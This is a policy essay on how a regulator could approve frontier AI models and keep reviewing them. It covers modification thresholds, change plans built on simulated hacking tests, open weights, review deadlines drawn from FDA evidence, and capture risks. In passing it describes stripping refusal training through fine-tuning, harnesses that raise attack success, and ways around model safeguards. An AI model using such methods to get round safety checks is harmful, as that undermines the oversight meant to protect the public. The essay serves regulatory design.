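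A third of the original training computation is a very high threshold. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens. Computation is roughly proportional to the amount of training text, so a customer would have to train the model on about 5 trillion more tokens to become a provider. A customer that used 10 million tokens to remove the model's refusal training would be below the threshold by a factor of about 500,000.

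The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications now reach the threshold and describes it as mainly forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* presents this as support for innovation, since most companies that adapt a model will avoid a provider's duties. It adds that the guidelines are not legally binding and that each case needs individual assessment. The one-third test is clear and easy to apply for a company planning an ordinary adaptation, but it is a poor guide to danger because it measures the computing power used to make a change rather than the effect of the change.

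The code of practice focuses more on effects. A developer must update its model report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its argument for the model's safety has been seriously weakened. The code's examples include further training, additional tools, more computation per answer, new uses, serious incidents involving the model or a similar one, and developments that cast doubt on the original tests. A developer that deliberately changes the model must finish the new assessment and the updated report before releasing the change.

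These triggers cover most of the seven changes in the first table, including the discovery of a new method. Their weakness is that the code qualifies many of them with the word "materially" without setting a numerical threshold. A developer that expects a new tool to make little difference could decide that no new assessment is needed, when doing the assessment might be the only way to discover the mistake.

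The AI Act also has an exemption for planned changes, similar to the FDA's change plans for medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 43* applies it to high-risk AI systems that continue to learn in use. A change is not a "substantial modification" if the provider determined it at the first conformity assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation. The exemption does not cover general-purpose models, which do not go through that assessment. A law requiring approval of frontier models would create an initial assessment for them, and could adopt the same exemption.

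California's SB 53 requires a new public report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", as quoted in Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). The phrase sets no numerical threshold. Because it refers to a modified model, a developer could argue that adding a new tool doesn't count, even if the tool doubles the model's success rate at hacking.

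### Keeping the model frozen, as in aviation

Aviation regulators take a simpler approach to machine learning, which is to keep the model from changing. The British Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) recommends that early machine-learning models "remain fixed" after training. It warns that systems that adapt in use would be very hard to certify for safety-related functions until engineers have better ways to show that they are safe. It also suggests surrounding the model with conventionally built monitors to keep the whole system's behaviour within limits.

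Freezing the model works for an aircraft because the recommendation also limits the model to a defined operational design domain, the set of conditions for which its designers built it. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* includes landing guidance and automatic taxiing among its examples. In uses like these, the aircraft maker chooses the sensors and the software around the model, and a pilot cannot replace that software.

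A frontier model on general release has no such domain. Even if the developer froze the weights, customers could still give the model new tools and run it for longer. Freezing would also block useful repairs, such as further training against a newly discovered way around the safeguards. But a freeze would give the regulator a fixed baseline for comparing later results, and a developer might accept one for a few months in return for a lighter review.

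### Continuing the review after release

If abilities can rise without an update, the regulator has to keep checking the model after approval. The code of practice requires developers to give the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip a report if the model's abilities and behaviour have not changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model is no riskier than one already assessed. Six months is a long time in this field, but the code also requires developers to monitor their models between reports, for example by collecting users' complaints and watching public forums and known malware.

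The code requires the developer's report to describe the foreseeable conditions under which its argument for the model's safety would no longer hold. If one of them occurs, the developer must update the report. This requirement would be particularly useful in an approval regime. The British notice on military aircraft similarly recommends monitoring for evidence against the safety case.

A regulator could make this more precise by attaching an indicator, a regularly measured number, to each important claim in the safety case. Suppose the developer in the invented example claims that its classifiers block 99 per cent of attempts to use the model for hacking. An independent team makes 1,000 new attempts every week, and if more than 20 get through, the developer must reopen that part of the safety case. If the claim is true, a false alarm should occur about once in twelve years. If the true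 rate falls to 97 per cent, the next weekly test will very probably exceed the limit.

Indicators cover only dangers someone has thought to measure, and a developer that runs its own tests has a reason to choose easy ones. Outside testers can help with both problems. The code requires developers to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as no riskier than one already assessed. Developers normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

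### A change plan for the invented model

Suppose the regulator approved the example model in September after the model succeeded in 8 of 200 simulated attacks. The test used the reserve network with active defenders, 100 million tokens per run and no safeguards. The two sides then agreed the following plan. All the figures are invented, and a real regulator would need experiments to set them.

| Change since September | Allowed without notice | Allowed after the agreed test | Needs new approval |
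|---|---|---|---|
| Further training, as a share of the original computation | Up to 0.01% | Up to 1% | More than 1% |
| Fine-tuning on the developer's service, per customer | Up to 10 million tokens | Up to 1 billion tokens | More than 1 billion tokens |
| Tools and harness, by the rise in score on 2,000 short hacking exercises | Up to 5 points | Up to 20 points | More than 20 points |
| Computation the service allows per task | Up to 100 million tokens | Up to 1 billion tokens | More than 1 billion tokens |
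| Safeguards, by the share of 1,000 new attack attempts blocked | At least 99% | At least 97% | Less than 97% |
| Access to the version with fewer safeguards | Up to 50 vetted firms | Up to 200 vetted firms | More than 200 firms, or anyone unvetted |

For a change in the third column, the developer gives the regulator ten working days' notice and repeats the 200 attacks on the updated product, with safeguards off and at the new computing limit if that is higher. The developer may go ahead if no more than 12 attacks succeed. Any tool that can reach a network also needs this test, even if the score on the short exercises barely changes. The developer adds up all its changes since September, much as EASA does with changes to an aircraft.

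The pass mark is stricter than the original limit of fewer than 1 in 10 because the developer may run the test many times a year. A version with a true success rate of 12 per cent would meet the original limit about 1 time in 6, but would meet the pass mark of 12 successes or fewer only about 1 time in 280. However, a version no better at hacking than September's would fail by chance about 1 time in 17, so the plan should allow one repeat after a failure, with the regulator watching and both results on the record.

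The row for tools and harness is based on measured results because a description of the change could mislead. The features that helped GPT-6 Astra so much on the puzzle games added no new tool, and a developer might sincerely have called them an improvement to memory. They would have gone through without notice under a plan that covered only new tools. Under this plan, a 36-point rise on the short exercises would require new approval.

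The limits on training are weaker, because a small amount of extra training can sometimes change a model a lot. The regulator could partly make up for this by running its own attack test every month on whatever version the public is using.

### The December tools and a February discovery

The developer plans to add its network scanner on 1 December. The scanner can reach a network, so the developer gives notice in mid-November and repeats the 200 attacks. If 11 attacks succeed, the developer can release the scanner on time. If 22 succeed, it can release the other December tools without the scanner, or apply for new approval.

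Before accepting either result, the regulator should ask whether customers could already have connected their own scanner, since free ones are easy to find. If they could, the September test should have included one, and the official scanner mainly makes an existing ability more convenient. A score of 22 in November would then indicate a fault in the September approval as well as a problem with the update. This is the practical reason to test a model with the best tools its users could obtain, not just those the developer supplies.

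In February, a researcher publishes a free harness that helps the model keep track of a long attack, and the unchanged model now succeeds in 60 of 200 runs. The plan handles this less well, because the developer has changed nothing and so none of the six rows applies. A reactor operator's eight questions would not help either, because the operator asks them only when it wants to change something.

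The plan therefore needs a clause that depends on evidence about the model. It could give the developer three working days to tell the regulator about any credible report that the approved version would succeed in more than 12 runs. The developer and the regulator would then repeat the test within ten more working days. If 13 to 19 runs succeeded, the model would stay on sale and the regulator would test it weekly. If 20 or more succeeded, only vetted firms could use the service for network tasks while the regulator decided whether the classifiers still kept the risk acceptable. The regulator would have to decide within 30 days and give written reasons.

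The developer might object that it would lose business through no fault of its own. Drug companies accept a similar risk, because a medicine can lose its approval when a side effect appears in patients, even though the drug hasn't changed. The developer would at least know the numbers in advance. When Anthropic and the US government disagreed over a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards, they had no published test that could have settled how serious it was.

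A developer might also avoid looking for problems with its model, so the clause should let outside researchers report them directly to the regulator. The regulator would need its own copy of the test and enough computing power to run it.

### Models whose weights are public

Almost all of this plan depends on the developer running the model on its own computers. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can retrain the model, remove its refusals, run it without classifiers and give it as much computation as they can afford. If the weights had been published in the February case, the developer could not have restricted network tasks or recalled the model, because users would have had their own copies.

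For these models, the regulator has to judge possible future changes before release. It could ask an independent team to spend a month making the model as dangerous as possible by removing its refusals, training it on hacking and trying several harnesses. The most dangerous version would have to meet the pass mark, with a margin for anything the team missed. In the example, the regulator might accept no more than 4 successes in 200 runs with ten times the usual computation.

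The EU guidelines give some support for making the original developer responsible for such changes. The Commission justifies its one-third threshold partly by arguing that the developer cannot reasonably foresee how a modification that large would change the risk. This seems to imply that the developer should allow for smaller modifications, which include nearly all the fine-tuning that people do today.

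Staged release would help as well. The code's examples of safeguards include limiting access and withholding the weights at first. If the example developer had offered the model only through its own service for six months, the February harness would have appeared before anyone could download the weights, but it might as easily have appeared in the seventh month.

Supporters of open models can fairly reply that one more release adds little danger if equally capable weights are already public. The code reflects a version of this argument by exempting a model from the rules on guarding against theft if it is less capable than one that anyone can download. In an approval regime, the regulator could run the same attack test on the best public model and approve a new model that scored no higher. It would have to compare the two after retraining and with the same harnesses, because one may be easier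 to make more dangerous even if their scores were equal on release day.

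## How long sign-off takes, and whether early contact weakens the regulator

A month spent trying to make an open model dangerous is a long delay for the AI industry. Epoch AI found that between February 2024 and June 2026, a model typically held first place on its capabilities index, which combines many test scores, for about seven weeks. Opponents of approval therefore worry most about time. Early contact with the regulator can save time, but some supporters of approval worry that officials who have helped to prepare a product for a year may find it hard to reject it.

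### Review periods and what they include

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) gives the target times that drug regulators in several countries set for their decisions. The table also includes the periods proposed for AI, the time for one reactor design, and Castro's estimate for aircraft.

| Product | Review period |
|---|---|
| New drug, United States | 300 days, or 180 for priority drugs |
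| New drug, European Union | 210 or 150 days |
| New drug, Japan | 360 or 270 days |
| New aircraft, United States | Five to nine years |
| NuScale's small reactor, United States | About three and a half years for the safety review, and nearly six until certification |
| Frontier model, June 2026 order | Up to 30 days |
| Frontier model, AI Safety Board bill | 45 days |

These periods cover different amounts of work. The drug targets count from when the company submits its results, after human trials that typically last five to ten years. The FDA then reads a file that can exceed 100,000 pages, but it does not repeat the trials. The aircraft figure includes much of the time the manufacturer spends on its own tests. Government testers of an AI model would have to run many of their experiments within the 30 or 45 days, so the limit is tighter than a comparison with the FDA's 300 days suggests.

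### What a review takes from a seven-week lead

A typical lead is seven weeks, or 49 days. If a developer with a finished model waits 30 days for the government while its rivals do not wait, it loses about 61 per cent of that lead and has 19 days left. A 45-day wait leaves it 4 days. Under the 90-day window in the May draft of the executive order, a typical successor could have overtaken the model about six weeks before the public could use it.

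For most developers the loss would be smaller. If the law makes every leading company wait 30 days, they all launch a month later and their order stays the same. Their lead shrinks only against companies outside the rules, such as foreign ones or, in a voluntary scheme, those that refuse to take part. A model also keeps selling after it loses first place. The interest on the training money during the wait is modest too, at about $8 million for a $1 billion training run financed at 10 per cent a year.

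Open models are further behind, by about four months in 2026 according to Epoch AI, so a 30-day review would use up about a quarter of that gap. If anyone can download an equally capable model four months later, holding back a dangerous one gives hospitals and banks only about four months to repair their software, unless the regulator can hold back the open model too.

Uncertainty about the release date may harm a developer more than the 30 days themselves. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) reports that companies plan launches months ahead and coordinate them with customers' own projects. In it, security executive Trevor Horwitz expects large developers to absorb a review more easily than small ones. Some preparation has to start well before the model is ready. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*,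 Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) advise developers to test internally how well their models can hack and to find staff with security clearances, which can take months to obtain.

### What early agreement could save

Suppose the regulator in the invented example needs 25 days to build the simulated network, 10 to settle the number of runs and the pass mark, 8 to run the attacks, 10 to test the classifiers and 7 to write its decision. The developer finishes training the model on 30 June and completes the classifiers on 10 August. The two sides could complete the first two tasks in the spring, because neither task requires a finished model.

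If the model passes at the first attempt, early agreement brings the regulator's decision forward by only two days, from 29 August to 27 August, because the regulator has to wait for the classifiers either way. Early agreement makes a much bigger difference if the model fails the attack test and the developer needs 30 days to repair it.

| Step | Terms agreed in the spring | Terms agreed after training |
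|---|---|---|
| First attack results | 8 July | 12 August |
| Repair finished | 7 August | 11 September |
| Second attack results | 15 August | 19 September |
| Classifier tests finished | 25 August | 29 September |
| Decision | 1 September | 6 October |

Early agreement saves five of the seven weeks here. The developer therefore benefits mainly from learning of a failure while there is still time to fix it. If the regulator had to replace the agreed test in August, much of the saving would disappear.

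### Drugs approved just before the deadline

A legal deadline is another way to limit delay. The FDA has worked to deadlines since 1992, when Congress allowed it to charge drug companies fees, which paid for more reviewers, and the agency accepted time limits on its reviews in return. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

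In *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) compared the safety of drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with that of drugs it approved at other times. (Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*) Approvals clustered in the last weeks before the deadline. Drugs in the pre-deadline group had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons, 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, and 3.3 times the odds of the maker discontinuing at least one dosage form.

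The estimates were imprecise because withdrawals are rare. The 95 per cent confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8, so the study was better evidence that a difference existed than of its size.

FDA officials disputed the findings in the same journal that year. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) used more measures of safety and again found more problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Data from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that this may have been because the agency had too little time at the end of a review to settle a drug's label and plan how to manage its risks.

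Three critics, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, replied in *Time Enough for Safety*. Two of them were among the officials who had disputed the first study. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes a further study by FDA officials, which covered more than 200 drugs that companies had submitted since November 1997 and launched before 2010. The study found that neither the size of the trials nor how close approval came to the deadline predicted later withdrawals or boxed warnings. But only 11 of the drugs had been withdrawn for safety reasons and only 30 had received boxed warnings, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

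Other researchers counted a broader set of safety events and found them 1.9 times as frequent among products approved near a deadline, but less than half as frequent among products that the FDA had reviewed in under 200 days. Speed alone therefore doesn't seem to be the problem, although the products reviewed quickly may have had unusually clear evidence.

Cohen and colleagues found a similar pattern where no formal deadline applied. In the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.6 per cent of the approvals they studied came in December, compared with 8.3 per cent if approvals were spread evenly. Approvals also rose at the ends of months and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these rushes had more reports of serious side effects than other drugs, after the researchers adjusted for the type of disease and other differences. They estimate that hurried reviews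 cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. This estimate is rough, and they could not count the patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner.

It is still disputed whether formal deadlines made drugs less safe, but the bunching of decisions around them is reason enough for caution in AI. A 30-day limit would leave much less time to recover from a broken test than a 300-day limit. Competing developers also watch each other's launches, so they might submit models in the same fortnight.

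Carpenter and colleagues describe an imbalance in the regulator's incentives that would apply here too. A missed deadline is obvious at once and may cost the agency money, whereas a bad approval may not be discovered for years. An official with a doubtful result on day 29 would therefore be under pressure to approve.

A law could reduce that pressure by setting deadlines for the early steps as well as the last one. In the example, the regulator might have to comment on the test plan within 15 days in the spring and report the attack results within 3 days of getting them. It could extend the final deadline once, by 10 days, if it published its reasons. The conditions of use should be in draft before the final week, because this kind of work may have suffered at the FDA.

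Cohen and colleagues suggest spreading approvals more evenly, or reviewing some of those from busy periods a second time before they become final. An AI regulator could do the second for any model it approved in the last three days. The developer would release the model to vetted partners first, and a new team would have two weeks to check the file before general release.

### How a regulator can become a partner

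Early contact gives even honest officials a stake in the product. If they helped to choose the test in February, a failure in July may reflect on their own judgement. They also come to like the engineers they talk to every week, while the people a bad model might harm take no part in those conversations. *Certified Safe* proposes that the developer and the regulator write the requirements and the test plan together during training, so its scheme would face this risk at every leading company.

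In aviation the two sides come closer still, because the FAA lets employees of large manufacturers make many findings on its behalf. The arrangement gives the agency the use of far more specialists than it could hire, and it has coexisted with a very good safety record. *Certified Safe*, published in 2024, counted only two deaths in US commercial aviation since 2010. (A collision with an army helicopter over Washington killed 67 people in January 2025, but the airliner's design did not cause it.)

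But these employees depend on the manufacturer for their pay and promotion. The House committee that investigated the 737 MAX cited a 2016 survey of Boeing staff who did this work, in which 39 per cent reported potential undue pressure. About 1,500 people at Boeing did the work, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. The 2020 aircraft certification law requires the FAA itself to approve the engineers whom the big manufacturers choose, and allows fines for managers who interfere with them.

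An AI regulator could let the developer's staff do work that requires little judgment, such as running 200 attacks on a network the regulator has supplied and recording everything the model does. The regulator should decide for itself whether cheating counts as success and whether an unexpected skill is dangerous, because those decisions can turn a failure into a pass.

### The FDA and Biogen

The best-documented recent case of close contact concerns aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. The drug removes deposits of a protein called amyloid from the brain. Biogen stopped two large trials of it in March 2019 after an independent committee concluded that they were unlikely to succeed.

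Two months later, Biogen's head of research discussed the data with Billy Dunn, the director of the FDA's neuroscience office, at a conference in Philadelphia. In June the agency and the company agreed to analyse the results together. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report by the House Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce Committees, found that the FDA and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges over the next year. Nobody formally recorded 66 of these, and the FDA could not establish the total.

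The two sides then wrote a joint briefing document for the outside experts who would advise on approval. The FDA had previously used that format only for cancer drugs on which there was broad agreement. At one point, FDA staff asked Biogen to take a paragraph the agency had written and move it to the company's section. The agency's statisticians had serious doubts about the data, and the committees concluded that the document did not adequately represent such disagreements.

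In November 2020, no member of the expert panel voted to recommend ordinary approval, and an internal FDA council was also unfavourable the following April. The agency then switched to accelerated approval, which can rest on a surrogate endpoint, in this case the reduction in amyloid. After three weeks of review on the new basis, it approved the drug on 7 June 2021 in a letter from Dunn. Three panel members resigned. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, later agreed to pay for the drug only for patients in approved studies. Biogen earned just $3 million from the drug in 2021 and has since abandoned it.

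The FDA said its staff had acted appropriately, according to Roll Call's *House report questions FDA's approval of Alzheimer's drug* (2022). The agency's internal review found that the lack of Alzheimer's treatments justified the early contacts, but that the collaboration "exceeded the norm in some respects" and the joint document was inappropriate. Lecanemab, another antibody that removes amyloid, slowed patients' decline in a later trial, so the endpoint had some basis. But that result did not show that aducanumab worked, and it came too late to justify the 2021 decision.

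Biogen had chosen its trials' main outcomes in advance, but the working group formed after those trials had apparently failed. The agency and the company were therefore interpreting known results together, which made it easier for both to find a more favourable reading. Officials who help to choose an AI test before anyone knows the results have much less opportunity to do that. The case is therefore a stronger argument against close collaboration in July and August than against a meeting in January.

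### Keeping contact without losing independence

The main argument for early contact is that a regulator needs time to understand what it is judging. For this reason, FDA guidance recommends that agency staff advise companies during development. An AI regulator that first saw a model a few weeks before its decision would have to learn in that time how the model's harness worked, which tools it could use and where its safeguards might fail. It would probably get most of its answers from the developer, so late contact can make officials more dependent on the company. When the FAA certified the 737 MAX, its specialists knew too little about the flight-control system.

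The regulator can keep the benefits of early contact if it controls how that contact happens. The FDA's internal review of the Aduhelm case, finished about a week before the approval, and the later congressional report both recommended better records of dealings with companies. An AI regulator could log every call and message about the review, including informal ones, and publish a summary when the model goes on sale. A log would not have stopped Dunn's conversation in Philadelphia, but his colleagues could have asked about it sooner.

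The regulator could also separate the staff who give advice from those who decide. One team would negotiate the test plan with the developer, and another, which had never met the developer, would judge the results. The second team would have to accept the agreed criteria unless a reopening condition applied, because otherwise the developer could not rely on anything the first team had signed. Once the results arrived, the developer would answer written questions but would not help draft the decision.

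Outside experts can add a further check, as the Aduhelm panel tried to do. That panel's vote was only advice, and its members worked from a document the company had helped to write. A panel reviewing AI models should get a paper written by the regulator alone, which sets out in full any disagreement among the regulator's staff. The regulator could still overrule the panel, but it should have to publish its reasons before the model goes on sale. Panel members would need security clearances for secret tests, which would make suitable people harder to find.

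The regulator could publish the scores, the conditions of use and the dissenting opinions while keeping the details of the simulated network secret. This would let outsiders judge whether it had become too close to a company. After several years, researchers could check whether the models whose developers met the regulator most often, or that were approved latest, had caused more incidents.

### Staff, access and money

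These protections need more staff than the current testing bodies have. A think tank that wanted a larger budget for CAISI, the US testing centre, estimated that it had about 30 staff and had received $30 million in total funding since 2024. Britain's AI Security Institute is much larger, and has reported a budget of about £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to large public computing facilities.

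If an approval regulator assigned six people to advise on and test each model, and three others to decide whether to approve it, three models at once would occupy 27 people. An agency of 30 would have only three left to build new tests and check models already on sale. Merging the two teams would save staff, but the same people would then advise a company and decide on its model, just when several companies were pressing for quick decisions.

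Both bodies also rely on developers' consent for access to unreleased models, and neither can insist on a version without safeguards. An approval law would strengthen the testers' position, because a developer that refused access would get no sign-off. The testers would then hold some of the industry's most valuable secrets, and *Certified Safe* recommends that the regulator have strong information and personnel security before the regime begins.

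Taxpayers fund the testing in both countries, but the industry could pay for an approval regime. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review a new drug application that contains clinical data, and the NRC recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, partly by billing for its reviewers' hours. Fees would let the regulator hire more staff as the number of models grows.

The FDA's fees came with deadlines, though, and an agency that fears for its income has a reason to decide on time even when it has doubts. An annual levy on every large developer, in proportion to its revenue or computing power, would be safer. Congress would set the rate, and the regulator would receive the same amount whether it approved a model, refused it or took an extra ten days. The same think tank suggested up to $100 million a year for CAISI. If the regulator had that budget and reviewed 12 models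 a year, each review would cost about $8 million, or less than 1 per cent of a $1 billion training run.
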